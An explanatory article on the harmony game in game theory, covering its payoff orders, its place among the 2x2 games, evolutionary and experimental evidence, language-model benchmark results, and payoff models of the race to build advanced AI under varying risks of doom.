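# The harmony game and its use in classifying AI races

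## The payoffs that define the game, and its place among the 2x2 games

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its smallest models are the 2x2 games, in which two players each choose between two actions without seeing the other's choice. The harmony game is a 2x2 game in which each player does best by cooperating, whatever the other does, and both get the outcome they like most when both cooperate. Because self-interest already leads the players to that outcome, the game is mostly useful for comparison with other games. Someone who describes a fishery, an arms race or a race to build advanced AI as a prisoner's dilemma is making a claim about how the players rank the four possible outcomes, and a different ranking would make it a harmony game.

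Four letters stand for a player's payoffs in those outcomes. R (reward) is the payoff when both players cooperate, S (sucker) when the player cooperates alone, T (temptation) when it defects alone, and P (punishment) when both defect. In a symmetric game, both players have the same four payoffs. Here is a harmony game with R = 4, T = 3, S = 2 and P = 1. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

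| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 4, 4 | 2, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |

If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 4 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If the column player defects, the row player gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperating is therefore the row player's dominant action, meaning that it gives a higher payoff than the alternative whatever the other player does. The row player doesn't need to trust the column player or predict their choice. The game is symmetric, so the same is true for the column player.

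A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing its own choice alone. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium because a player who switched would drop from 4 to 3. No other cell is an equilibrium, because a player who defects alone could go from 3 to 4 by cooperating, and if both defect, either could go from 1 to 2. Mutual cooperation is therefore the only equilibrium, and it is also the best outcome for both players, since 4 is the highest payoff in the table.

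Cooperation is the dominant strategy when R > T and S > P. The definition also requires R to be the highest of the four payoffs, though some authors omit this condition. Only the order of the payoffs matters here, so if the 4s were 400s, both players would still cooperate for the same reasons.

### The four games on the other side of the comparison

| Game | Payoff order | Best reply to cooperation | Best reply to defection | Equilibrium |
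|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Defect | Defect | Both defect |
| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | Cooperate | Defect | Both cooperate, or both defect |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | Defect | Cooperate | One defects, the other cooperates |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | Defect | Defect | Both defect |

Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, an essay on why states cooperate with no authority above them, retells the stories behind the first three names. Two suspects can each stay silent or inform on the other. Each does better by informing, whatever the partner does, and so both draw a moderate sentence where silence would have brought a light one. In the stag hunt, a group of hunters surrounds a stag. A hunter who leaves to chase a rabbit eats lightly and the rest eat nothing, so staying makes sense only for a hunter who expects the others to stay. In chicken,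 two drivers head for each other down the middle of a road. Each would most like to see the other swerve, and a collision is the worst result for both. (Chicken also goes by the names hawk-dove and snowdrift.)

Deadlock has no famous story, but Oye's example is a United States and a Soviet Union that both prefer racing to arms control. As in the prisoner's dilemma, both players defect because defection is their dominant strategy. But in Deadlock they rank mutual defection above mutual cooperation, so neither would have been better off if both had cooperated.

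### How many games there are

A player can rank four outcomes without ties in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways, so two players give 24 × 24 = 576 tables of ranks. Swapping the rows or columns of a table does not change the game, so each game appears four times, which leaves 144 games. Twelve of these are symmetric. The other 132 form 66 pairs, in which the two games differ only by swapping the row and column players. If it does not matter which player is which, each pair counts once, and the total is 66 + 12 = 78. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) uses the same derivation.

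The count of 78 comes from Anatol Rapoport and Melvin Guyer's 1966 paper *A Taxonomy of 2x2 Games*. Williams, who later counted the games with three actions for each player (nearly two billion), credits them with the exact number and the full list. Rapoport's *Exploiter, leader, hero, and martyr* (1967) gives the same count, with twelve of the games symmetric. The count of 144 comes from David Robinson and David Goforth's 2005 book on the topology of the 2x2 games. They counted mirror images separately because they wanted to lay out all the games on a 12-by-12 chart, a "periodic table" in which similar games sit side by side. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that applies game theory to AI safety risks, mistakenly credits Rapoport and Guyer with the count of 144. *TMGBench* (2024), which tests the strategic reasoning of language models on all 144 games, attributes it correctly.

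Rapoport and Guyer also sorted their 78 games into ten categories. The phrase "no conflict" comes from this classification, where it had a wider meaning than it has today. *Integrating Strategic Properties with Social Perspectives* (2025) describes how they found the "natural outcome" of each game. If both players have a dominant action, both take it. If only one has, that player takes it and the other makes the best reply. If neither has, and exactly one outcome is Pareto efficient (meaning that no other outcome is better for both players), they settle on that one. Otherwise, each player makes the maximin choice, which is the action whose worst result is least bad. Games in which the natural outcome gives both players their highest payoff are "absolutely stable", or no-conflict, games.

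*Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) puts 21 of the 78 games in the no-conflict group and 57 outside it, using the simpler test of whether the two players share a favourite outcome. They do in a quarter of the 144 games, or 36. Six of those are symmetric and the other thirty form fifteen mirror pairs, which makes 21. One of the six is the stag hunt. It has no dominant action and only one efficient outcome, so the third step of the procedure has both hunters choose the stag before risk is considered. If the maximin step came earlier, both would choose the rabbit. Bruns (2018), in *From Tragedy to Win-win*, a paper on shared resources, lists the stag hunt among the social dilemmas because distrust can leave both players stuck at the worse equilibrium. In a harmony game, the players not only share a favourite outcome but also have a dominant action that leads to it.

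Rapoport's 1967 abstract is imprecise in a similar way. It calls eight of the twelve symmetric games trivial because both players most prefer the same outcome, but this is true of only six. The other two must be deadlock and a close relative of it, in which dominant actions lead both players to their second-best result.

### Three orders, three names

Of the 24 ways to order R, S, T and P, six make cooperation dominant, and three of those six rank R highest. Bruns has a name for each of the three.

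| Payoff order | Name | Other names in Bruns | If one player defects alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| R > T > S > P | No Conflict | Concord, Boring | The defector gets more than the cooperator |
| R > S > T > P | Harmony | Anti-Boring | The cooperator gets more than the defector |
| R > S > P > T | Peace | none | The cooperator gets more, and the defector gets the worst payoff of all |

The table at the start of this section, with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, shows the game called No Conflict. A player who defects in this game loses a point but scores higher than the other player, which matters if players care about beating each other.

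Peace differs from No Conflict and Harmony, where a player who cooperates always raises the other's payoff as well as their own. In Peace, P is higher than T, so a player who cooperates against a defector leaves that defector worse off than mutual defection would. This conflict of interest doesn't affect the outcome, because both players do better by cooperating.

Outside this literature, the names vary. *Cognitive biases shape the evolution of zero-sum norms* (2025) uses "Harmony" as Bruns does, for R > S > T > P. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026), a study of coordination among language-model agents, uses the same name for a game with R = 5, T = 3, S = 2 and P = 1, which is the No Conflict order. Neither usage is wrong, and both games have a dominant action that leads both players to their best outcome. But a lone defector gets more than its rival in only one of them, so readers have to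 check the payoffs to know which game is meant. From here on, "harmony game" covers all three orders, and "No Conflict" means R > T > S > P.

Three of the twelve symmetric games are harmony games and one is the prisoner's dilemma, so if payoffs were drawn at random, harmony games would be three times as common as prisoner's dilemmas. Bruns makes a broader version of this point about the whole chart and suggests that a preoccupation with tragedy may have distorted what people expect of the world. He also grants that how often each game occurs in practice is an empirical question. This is a large concession, because the payoffs of a fishery or an arms race are not drawn at random.

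### Why R has to be on top

Swapping the action labels shows why the third condition in the definition matters. "Cooperate" and "defect" are only names for the two actions, so swapping them doesn't change the game, but it exchanges R with P and S with T.

Swapping the names of the two actions in deadlock changes its order from T > P > R > S to S > R > P > T. Now R > T and S > P, so the dominant action is called "cooperate", and both players prefer the result to mutual "defection". Deadlock has no dilemma, and under these labels it looks much like harmony. Bruns prints it in this form in his chart of the symmetric games. Unlike in harmony, though, R is not the highest payoff. Each player would most like to be the only one taking the dominant action, but since both take it, both get their second-best outcome. In a harmony game, both get their best.

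The same exchange applied to the prisoner's dilemma gives S > P > R > T, and here too "cooperation" is dominant. Defining the harmony game by dominance alone would therefore include a relabelled prisoner's dilemma. The choice of labels for deadlock matters in current AI research. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives each round of its race the payoffs T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6, a deadlock in which the unsafe action is dominant.

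*GT-HarmBench* derives deadlock differently. It pairs each of six well-known symmetric games with a "dual", formed by swapping T and S. The dual of No Conflict is Harmony, the dual of the stag hunt is Peace, and the dual of the prisoner's dilemma is S > R > P > T, which is deadlock. The benchmark treats the duals as variations on the same strategic tensions. That seems fair for No Conflict and Harmony, but it is hard to accept for the prisoner's dilemma. That game is interesting because both players would prefer another outcome to its equilibrium, and its dual has no such equilibrium.

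### Turning one game into another

Bruns points out that people knew by 1976 that changing the payoffs could turn a prisoner's dilemma into chicken or a stag hunt. Robinson and Goforth mapped these changes. On their map, two games are neighbours if swapping two adjacent ranks in one player's payoffs turns one game into the other. The swap can be between worst and second-worst, second-worst and second-best, or second-best and best. Each player has three possible swaps, so every game has six neighbours. Getting from one symmetric game to another requires making the same swap for both players.

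The prisoner's dilemma has the payoff order T > R > P > S. Swapping T and R gives the stag hunt, R > T > P > S, and swapping P and S as well gives No Conflict, R > T > S > P. Chicken, T > R > S > P, differs from No Conflict only in the order of T and R. The four games can be arranged in a square according to whether a player should cooperate with a cooperator (R > T) and whether a player should cooperate with a defector (S > P). No Conflict is the only one of the four in which a player should cooperate in both cases.

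A rule or an institution could bring about each trade. It can raise R above T by punishing a player who exploits a cooperator or by rewarding joint cooperation. Oye gives examples from security policy. A state that buys defensive weapons instead of offensive ones has less to gain from a surprise attack, and troops stationed on an ally's troubled frontier serve as hostages because their own government would suffer if it abandoned them. A rule or an institution can also raise S above P by compensating a player who cooperates alone or by making mutual defection worse.

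The effect of a fine depends on which defections the rule covers. Suppose a prisoner's dilemma has the payoffs T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1. If an authority charges 1.5 to anyone who defects against a cooperator, T falls to 2.5, below R, and the game becomes a stag hunt. The players can now cooperate safely if they trust each other, but will keep defecting if they don't. If the authority instead charges 1.5 for every defection, including mutual defection, T falls to 2.5 and P to 0.5, so the order is R > T > S > P. This fine reverses the order of both T and R and P and S, and the players no longer need to trust each other to cooperate. A fine of 4 for every defection also puts T below S, which gives Harmony in Bruns's sense. All this assumes that someone can detect defection and collect the fine. Bruns adds that these changes can reverse. When violations become harder to spot or enforcement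 slackens, No Conflict can turn into chicken, and a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

He also suggests that chicken may be easier to solve than the prisoner's dilemma because it is one trade from No Conflict instead of two. His own account of the games in between gives some reason to doubt this. If the payoffs change for only one player, halfway from chicken to No Conflict, that player's dominant strategy is to cooperate, while the other still has chicken payoffs and replies by defecting. The defector gets its best outcome and the cooperator its second-worst. The defector then has no incentive to accept the second half of the reform, and may have supported the first half for this reason. The last step from the stag hunt to No Conflict avoids this problem. Changing one player's payoffs is enough there, because once one hunter is certain to stay, the other's best reply is to stay as well.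 Between the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, a half-finished reform fails because the player with unchanged payoffs defects and the other's best reply is to defect too.

Payoffs can also change when the players learn something, even if the rules stay the same. Bruns cites a 2013 study by Stephen DeCanio and Anders Fremstad, who identified 25 of the 144 games as possible models of climate negotiations, including the prisoner's dilemma, chicken, the stag hunt, No Conflict and Harmony. They concluded that which game the negotiators are in depends mainly on the perceived size of the global climate risk.

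### Harmony in the theory of international relations

Political scientists have also used the term "harmony", independently of these charts. Keohane (1984), in *After Hegemony*, a book on how states might go on cooperating after the decline of American dominance, used it for a situation in which actors who pursue their own interests, with no regard for others, automatically help the others reach their goals. His model case is the idealised market of the classical economists. Keohane distinguished harmony from cooperation, in which actors adjust their policies to each other because those policies would otherwise clash. In harmony there is nothing to negotiate. By his definition the players of a harmony game never cooperate, although the standard label for their choice is "cooperate". Keohane thought harmony rare in world politics. Even free trade among friendly countries, which benefits each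 of them overall, tends to produce discord at first, because some industries at home bear the costs of adjustment and governments protect them at foreigners' expense.

A year later Oye expressed harmony as a condition on payoffs. He wrote that if players prefer cooperating alone to defecting alone (S > T), they have no incentive to cheat, and self-interest leads to mutual gains without any coordination. His example is a government of pure economic liberals, who would keep their borders open whatever other countries did. The example fits the harmony game because it describes a dominant action, but the condition fits less well. No Conflict has T > S, so under Oye's condition it would be grouped with the games that need coordination, even though neither player can gain by defecting. The order R > P > S > T meets the condition, but a player in that game does better to defect against a defector.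 Oye's Harmony therefore covers the Harmony and Peace of the later charts but not No Conflict, the third member of the family.

He observed that game theorists had paid little attention to harmony or deadlock because their outcomes follow so directly from the payoffs, but he thought this a poor reason to leave them out of the study of real conflicts. Passing on a warning from the political scientist Harrison Wagner, he advised analysts who see conflict to consider deadlock before asking why states failed to act on a common interest, and analysts who see cooperation to consider harmony before explaining how states overcame temptation. Conduct alone often does not show which game rivals are in. Two rivals who both defect may be in a prisoner's dilemma, a deadlock or the bad equilibrium of a stag hunt, and they could gain from an agreement only in the first and last of these.

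## How cooperation spreads in the game, and why some players still defect

The case for cooperating in a harmony game assumes that players know the payoffs and pick the better action. Evolutionary game theorists work without this assumption. They imagine a large population in which each member always cooperates or always defects, meets others at random, and leaves offspring in proportion to its payoffs. Offspring behave as their parent did. If the players are people or firms, "offspring" can mean imitators.

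### The replicator equation

Let x be the share of cooperators. A cooperator meets another cooperator with probability x and a defector with probability 1 − x, so its average payoff is Rx + S(1 − x). A defector's average payoff is Tx + P(1 − x). The type with the higher average grows at the other's expense. In 1978 Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker turned this idea into the replicator equation, which for two actions is

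dx/dt = x(1 − x)[(R − T)x + (S − P)(1 − x)]

The bracket is the cooperators' average payoff minus the defectors'. The factor x(1 − x) is zero when everyone behaves alike, because selection can't change the mix when only one strategy is present. In a harmony game, R − T and S − P are both positive, so the bracket is positive for every x between 0 and 1, and cooperation spreads in any mixed population until everyone cooperates. With R = 4, T = 3, S = 2 and P = 1, both differences equal 1, so the bracket is always 1 and x follows the S-shaped curve of logistic growth. A population that starts with 1% cooperators reaches 50% after about 4.6 units of time and 99% after about 9.2.

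In *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?*, Karev (2024) sorts two-action games by the signs of the same two differences. If both are negative, as in the prisoner's dilemma, defection takes over. In chicken, cooperators do better than defectors when cooperators are rare and worse when they are common, so the population settles at a stable mixture. In the stag hunt, cooperators do better only when their share x is above a threshold, which is 1/2 for R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 1.

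Nothing else about the payoffs, including whether R is the highest, affects where the population ends up. In the relabelled prisoner's dilemma (S > P > R > T), the action called "cooperate" spreads just as surely as in a harmony game and leaves everyone worse off than before.

### The plane of S and T

Adding a constant to all four payoffs, or multiplying them by a positive number, changes only the speed of the process. Researchers therefore often fix R = 1 and P = 0 and describe a game by its S and T alone. In their review *Evolutionary game theory*, Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009) plot these games on a plane with four quadrants, with T on the horizontal axis and S on the vertical axis.

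| | T < 1 | T > 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **S > 0** | Harmony | Chicken (snowdrift) |
| **S < 0** | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |

Subtracting P from every payoff and dividing by R − P gives a game's position on the plane. The game with R = 4, T = 3, S = 2 and P = 1 is at T = 2/3 and S = 1/3, inside the harmony quadrant. The diagonal S = T divides this quadrant. No Conflict is below the diagonal, where a lone defector gets more than its partner, and Harmony in Bruns's sense is above it. Peace is further left, where T is negative.

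Deadlock does not appear on the plane because setting R = 1 and P = 0 puts R above P, and in deadlock P is above R. If the labels "cooperate" and "defect" are swapped, deadlock falls in the part of the harmony quadrant where S is above 1 and R is no longer the highest payoff. Placing a rivalry on the plane with the usual labels therefore assumes that both sides prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, which may be the point in dispute in an arms race.

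In biology, the natural example of the harmony game is by-product mutualism, in which an animal does what is best for itself and also benefits others. An animal that joins a huddle to keep warm also warms its neighbours. Roca and colleagues define cooperation as behaviour that lowers an individual's own fitness and raises that of others. By this definition, as by Keohane's, players of a harmony game don't cooperate, and their behaviour poses no puzzle for biologists.

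### Small populations and fast selection

The replicator equation assumes an infinite population and payoffs averaged over many meetings. Without either assumption, defectors can win a game of No Conflict.

The smallest mixed population has one cooperator and one defector, who can only play each other. With payoffs R = 4, T = 3, S = 2 and P = 1, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 2. The defector would have earned 4 by cooperating, but selection favours it because it earns more than its only rival. Chalub and Souza (2025), in *Insuperable strategies in two-player and reducible multi-player games*, analyse this case with the Moran process, in which at each step one individual reproduces, with probability proportional to its payoff, and one individual picked at random dies. The defector's descendants take over with probability T/(T + S), here 3/5. Chalub and Souza call a strategy "insuperable"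 if a player who uses it can never earn less than the opponent. In a symmetric 2x2 game, defection is insuperable whenever T > S, whatever R and P are.

In somewhat larger populations, defectors still have an advantage because players don't play against themselves, so a defector meets every cooperator while a cooperator meets all but itself. Chalub and Souza derive two critical sizes, (R − P)/(R − T) and (R − P)/(S − P). Below the smaller one, defectors take over more often than they would by chance, and above the larger one they do so less often. When R = 4, T = 3, S = 2 and P = 1, both sizes are 3. If a population of three has one defector and everyone plays everyone else, the defector collects 3 + 3 = 6 and each cooperator collects 4 + 2 = 6. With one more cooperator, the defector collects 9 and each cooperator collects 10. The critical sizes are larger when defecting lowers a player's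 payoff only slightly. When R = 11, T = 10, S = 2 and P = 1, both are 10.

A similar effect appears in games with more players. Suppose four people can each put one euro into a pot, which an organiser multiplies by five and divides equally. Each euro returns 1.25 euros to the person who gave it, so giving is the dominant strategy. If all four give, each gains 4 euros. If one holds back, that person gains 3.75 euros and the others gain 2.75 each, so the person who held back earns 0.25 euros less than by giving but finishes one euro ahead of the others.

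Cooperators can lose out even in a large population if selection is fast. *Time Scales in Evolutionary Dynamics* (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2006) describes a model in which s randomly chosen pairs play the game. One individual then reproduces, with probability proportional to its payoff, and its offspring replaces a random member of the population. All payoffs then return to zero and the cycle repeats. When s is very large, the results match the replicator equation. When s = 1, only the two individuals who have just played can reproduce. If they are the same type, that type reproduces whatever the values of R and P. The payoffs therefore matter only when a cooperator meets a defector, and then the defector is more likely to reproduce if T > S.

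They tried this with R = 1, T = 0.75, S = 0.25 and P = 0.01, a game of No Conflict. At s = 1 the defectors took over from almost any starting mix. For large populations, the 2009 review approximates the cooperators' probability of survival in this game as (2/3)^m, where m is the initial number of defectors. A single defector among a thousand cooperators therefore takes over about a third of the time, and ten defectors do so about 98% of the time.

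By s = 10, cooperators were winning again in populations of every size tested. This recovery depends on the payoffs, though. *The importance of selection rate in the evolution of cooperation*, a companion paper by the same authors, reports that defectors can still win other harmony games when s is about as large as the population.

Almost nobody plays when s = 1, so the distortion could be due to the tiny effective population. Roca and colleagues checked this by giving every individual some chance to reproduce regardless of the game. The distortion weakened but persisted when this background chance counted about as much as the game. When it counted ten times as much, the outcome was close to random. Selection this fast is unusual in nature, and they consider it more likely in social learning. People who copy whoever came out ahead in the last encounter they saw are close to the case of s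 = 1.

None of this threatens cooperation in the orders R > S > T > P and R > S > P > T, where S is higher than T.

### Players who want to be ahead

Players may also defect because they care about relative payoffs. Suppose each player's utility is its own payoff minus k times the other player's, where k measures how much it minds the other doing well. The payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 1 then become R = 4 − 4k, T = 3 − 2k, S = 2 − 3k and P = 1 − k.

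| k | R | T | S | P | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | No Conflict |
| 0.25 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 | No Conflict |
| 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1.5 | −2 | 0 | −2.5 | −0.5 | Deadlock |

R exceeds T, and S exceeds P, only if k is below 1/2. For k between 1/2 and 1, defection is therefore dominant, but both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At k = 1, only the difference between the payoffs matters, and the game is zero-sum. Above 1, each player dislikes the other's gain more than it values its own, and the game becomes deadlock.

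For other payoffs, cooperation stays dominant as long as k is below both (R − T)/(R − S) and (S − P)/(T − P). If R = 11, T = 10, S = 2 and P = 1, both thresholds are 1/9, so even a mild dislike of falling behind makes defection dominant. If R > S > T > P, both fractions are greater than 1, so no k below 1 turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma. A player who defects alone falls behind, so even a player who cares only about winning prefers to cooperate.

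Selection in small groups has the same mathematics as envy, so it produces the behaviour of envious players even if nobody in the group envies anyone. Karev restates a 2011 result by Christian Hilbe about an infinite population whose members interact and reproduce in random groups of N. The replicator equation still holds there if one replaces each payoff with (1 − 1/N) times the player's own payoff minus 1/N times the other's. Dividing by 1 − 1/N gives the player's own payoff minus 1/(N − 1) times the other's, which is the payoff of an envious player with k = 1/(N − 1). The critical population sizes found above for the two sets of payoffs, three and ten, therefore correspond to k = 1/2 and k = 1/9.

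### What people do

In the 1960s, Charles McClintock and other psychologists studied competitive motives with a "maximizing difference game", in which both players earn the most by cooperating and a player who defects can gain only a lead over the other. McClintock and McNeel (1966), in *Reward level and game playing behavior*, studied how play varies with the size of the rewards. A later experiment, *The effects of reward structure and partner's cooperation upon strategy*, used a modified prisoner's dilemma and varied whether each side played for money or for points. In one sample, people playing for points cooperated more when their partner stood to receive money. In another, people matched their partner's cooperation or competition only when they themselves were playing for money. The samples differed, possibly in socioeconomic background, so it is hard to draw a general rule from either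 result.

A much larger experiment covers the whole plane of S and T. Poncela-Casasnovas, Gutiérrez-Roig and colleagues recruited 541 visitors at a games festival in Barcelona for *Humans display a reduced set of consistent behavioral phenotypes in dyadic games* (2016). Each visitor played between 13 and 18 rounds on a tablet, each with a new anonymous partner and payoff table. R was always 10 and P always 5, while T ranged from 5 to 15 and S from 0 to 10. The two actions appeared as colours, so nobody saw the words "cooperate" or "defect". Every 40 points earned a ticket in a lottery for four 50-euro vouchers.

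| Game | Cooperation in Barcelona | Theoretical prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Harmony | 80% | 100% |
| Stag hunt | 46% | 50% |
| Chicken | 40% | 50% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 29% | 0% |

People cooperated far more in the harmony game than in any other, but they still defected in a fifth of their choices there, which lowered their own payoff whatever the partner did. To find out who made these choices, Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to group the players by how often they cooperated in each of the four games. "Optimists" (20% of players) cooperated when R > T, and "Pessimists" (21%) cooperated when S > P. Both rules lead to cooperation throughout the harmony quadrant. "Trustful" players (17%) cooperated almost everywhere, and 12% seemed to choose at random. The largest group, the "Envious" (30%), cooperated only in the part of the harmony quadrant where S was at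 least as high as T.

The Envious players changed their behaviour at the diagonal between No Conflict and Harmony, as the utility formula predicts for k = 1, where a player cares only about the margin. If every group had followed its rule exactly, players would have cooperated in about 94% of choices above the diagonal and about 64% below it. The reported 80% is an average over both parts. The data also varied least above the diagonal, which suggests most people made the same choice there.

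The researchers suggest that some players defect out of envy, a desire for status or lack of trust. Lack of trust is the least convincing explanation, because cooperating in a harmony game requires no trust. Misunderstanding probably explains some of the defection, since some players seemed to choose at random and cooperation in the harmony game rose slightly over the rounds. But it doesn't explain why a third of the players would change their behaviour at the line S = T. The stakes were also very low. Giving up two points to stay ahead meant losing a twentieth of a lottery ticket, so the experiment can't show how many of the Envious players would have given up something substantial for their lead.

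*Positive Harmony Transformations and Equilibrium Selection in Two-Player Games* (Zizzo, 2004) describes a simpler way to predict cooperation. It defines a game's "harmony" as the correlation between the two players' payoffs across all outcomes. In earlier experiments by Zizzo and a co-author, this and similar measures correlated with cooperation rates at between 0.56 and 0.96. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 in the appropriate order, the measure is −0.8 for the prisoner's dilemma and 0.8 for No Conflict. It is also 0.8 for Harmony, because swapping S and T leaves the correlation unchanged. The measure therefore does not distinguish No Conflict from Harmony, although the Envious players in Barcelona acted on the difference between them.

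### What language models do

*GT-HarmBench* tests language models on several games, including the harmony game, which it calls No Conflict. Its current version has 1,535 scenarios, down from 2,009 in an earlier one, and covers 15 models from 2024 and 2025, most of which now have successors. Only 28 of the scenarios are No Conflict games, and these are used as a sanity check. Each scenario is a story about a high-stakes decision, usually told without numerical payoffs, and the same model plays both sides.

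On average, the models chose the best joint outcome in about 100% of the No Conflict scenarios, compared with 57% in the stag hunt and 47% in the prisoner's dilemma. Thirteen of the 15 models scored 100% on No Conflict. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Qwen3 30B each scored 96%, which corresponds to one miss in 28.

These scores show that the models can recognise an option that is better for everyone when a story makes it plain, but not why they choose it. A model that always cooperates and one that always maximises its own payoff behave identically in a harmony game. Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated in 98% of the prisoner's dilemmas and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2%, yet both had perfect scores in No Conflict.

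Self-play distorts these results less than it does in the stag hunt, where a model benefits from facing a partner that reasons exactly as it does. In a harmony game, the best action is the same against any partner. The small number of scenarios is a bigger limitation. Even if the 28 were a random sample of such situations, a perfect score would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 10%, at 95% confidence. Running 15 models on the same 28 scenarios doesn't remove this uncertainty.

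The stories were also unusually clear, because GPT-5.1 wrote them and then filtered out any whose structure a reader might confuse with another game. People and states rarely face choices this clear, and a harmony game that looks like a prisoner's dilemma would be a harder test. The benchmark also puts little pressure on the models to compete. A model instructed to beat its rival would have a reason to defect even in these 28 scenarios.

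## How the risk of doom turns an arms race into a harmony game

People who doubt that anyone can stop the race to build advanced AI usually describe it as an arms race, in which each side would prefer that nobody built the technology but neither dares to stop. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts tested this description by writing down payoffs for three races. In each one, two players have 10 units of value and choose whether to build ("race", the defecting action) or not ("pause", the cooperating action).

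| Grace's race | R | T | S | P | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | 0 | 9 | −10 | −1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Safety-or-suicide race | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 | Stag hunt |
| Suicide race | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 | Harmony game |

In the arms race, weapons cost 1 unit, and a player with more weapons than the other takes all 10 of the other's units. A player who builds alone gains 9. If both build, neither takes anything and each loses 1 unit.

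In the suicide race, everything is destroyed if anyone builds. Both players lose their 10 units, and anyone who built also loses the 1 unit spent on building. If the rival pauses, a player gets 0 by pausing and −11 by racing. If the rival races, the player gets −10 by pausing and −11 by racing. Pausing is therefore dominant, and mutual pausing is the best outcome for both, which makes this a harmony game.

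Grace compares this situation to the way the world avoids eating sand. This takes no treaty, because almost nobody wants to eat sand and people know it. She argues that if AI is dangerous enough to be bad for whoever builds it, spreading good information could achieve much of the needed coordination, though irrational people and people with unusual values would still be a problem. They would be a far bigger problem than they are with sand, because one mistaken builder in the suicide race destroys everyone, not just themselves. Every player in a harmony game has a reason to pause, but one who misjudges the danger may not realize this.

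### Between the arms race and the suicide race

Few people think doom is certain, so Grace's safety-or-suicide race mixes the other two games. If anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that everything is destroyed. If the world survives, the players divide the gains as in the arms race. Each player does best by doing what the other does, as in a stag hunt.

Her example extends to any probability of doom. If q is the probability of doom when at least one player builds, the payoffs are:

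- R = 0
- T = 9(1 − q) − 11q = 9 − 20q
- S = −10
- P = −1(1 − q) − 11q = −1 − 10q

S doesn't depend on q, because a player who pauses while the rival races loses all 10 units either to the rival or to the AI.

| Probability of doom | Payoff order | Game |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.45 | T > R > P > S | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.45 to 0.9 | R > T > P > S | Stag hunt |
| 0.9 to 0.95 | R > T > S > P | Harmony game (No Conflict) |
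| 0.95 to 1 | R > S > T > P | Harmony game (Harmony) |

Grace doesn't calculate these thresholds, but they follow from her payoffs. She calls the numbers "made up" and points out that the loss from human extinction would be more than ten times the cost of the research. The thresholds are therefore no guide to how dangerous AI must be in reality. She concludes only that it is far from obvious that the world is in an arms race.

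The harmony zone in her model exists only because building has a cost. If the rival races, racing too costs a player 1 unit for certain, but it avoids a loss of 10 units to the rival if the world survives. Avoiding that loss is worth 10(1 − q) on average, where q is the probability of doom, so racing stops being worthwhile when q rises above 0.9. If building cost 0.1 units, the harmony zone would start at q = 0.99, and if building were free, it would vanish except at q = 1. Making doom worse doesn't widen the zone, because once the rival races, a player faces the same risk of doom whether or not they race too.

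### A model in which building is free

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Papenhausen, 2026) models a race to build superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, and leaves out the cost of building it. If the winner aligns the AI, so that it does what its builders want, the winner gains W and the loser loses W. If not, the result is doom and both lose D. When both sides race, each is equally likely to win, so the gains and losses of W cancel out on average and only the risk of doom remains.

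- R = 0
- T = (1 − q)W − qD
- S = −(1 − q)W − qD
- P = −qD

Racing against a rival who pauses is worthwhile only if T is positive. The prisoner's dilemma therefore becomes a stag hunt at

q = W/(W + D)

If doom is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%. If doom is 9 times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1%. Papenhausen considers 9 a conservative ratio, since doom means the complete loss of human control and probably extinction. A reader of the post objected that winning might be at least as good as doom is bad for someone who expects to shape the whole future according to their own values. The reader added that an individual might hope superintelligence would save them from dying of old age. Papenhausen replied that governments don't take life extension into account here, though the heads of AI companies might.

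Harmony appears in this model only at q = 1, and only weakly, because a player whose rival races gets −D whether it joins in or not. When q is below 1, P exceeds S by (1 − q)W. If the rival is going to build anyway, a second racer adds no danger and gets an even chance of winning if the AI turns out to be aligned. Grace's friends had made the same argument to her in 2022. They granted that racing would probably end in death, but thought that even a slight hope made it worth trying to be the side in control. She replied that safety work might help both sides. She also replied that foreign values might not be much worse than local ones, which would make W smaller in Papenhausen's terms.

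A stag hunt makes an agreement possible, but it doesn't make pausing safe. A player should pause only if the probability that the rival will pause is above (1 − q)W/(qD). With D = 9W, this gives:

| Probability of doom | Confidence needed that the rival will pause |
|---|---|
| 10% | 100% |
| 11% | 90% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 50% | 11% |

Papenhausen notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the probability of doom at 10% or more, and concludes that cooperation with China should be possible by the company leaders' own estimates. At 10%, though, even a slight doubt that the rival will cooperate makes racing the better choice. The game is a stag hunt at both 10% and 20%, but the case for an agreement is much stronger at 20%.

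### When a second racer adds danger

Papenhausen's model assumes that the first superintelligence can defeat any later one or prevent anyone from building it, so only the winner's AI can cause doom. In a comment on the post, Papenhausen points out that if a loser's misaligned AI could cause doom too, the race could be a harmony game over a range of probabilities. The comment gives no formula, but adding this possibility to the model would take only one more parameter.

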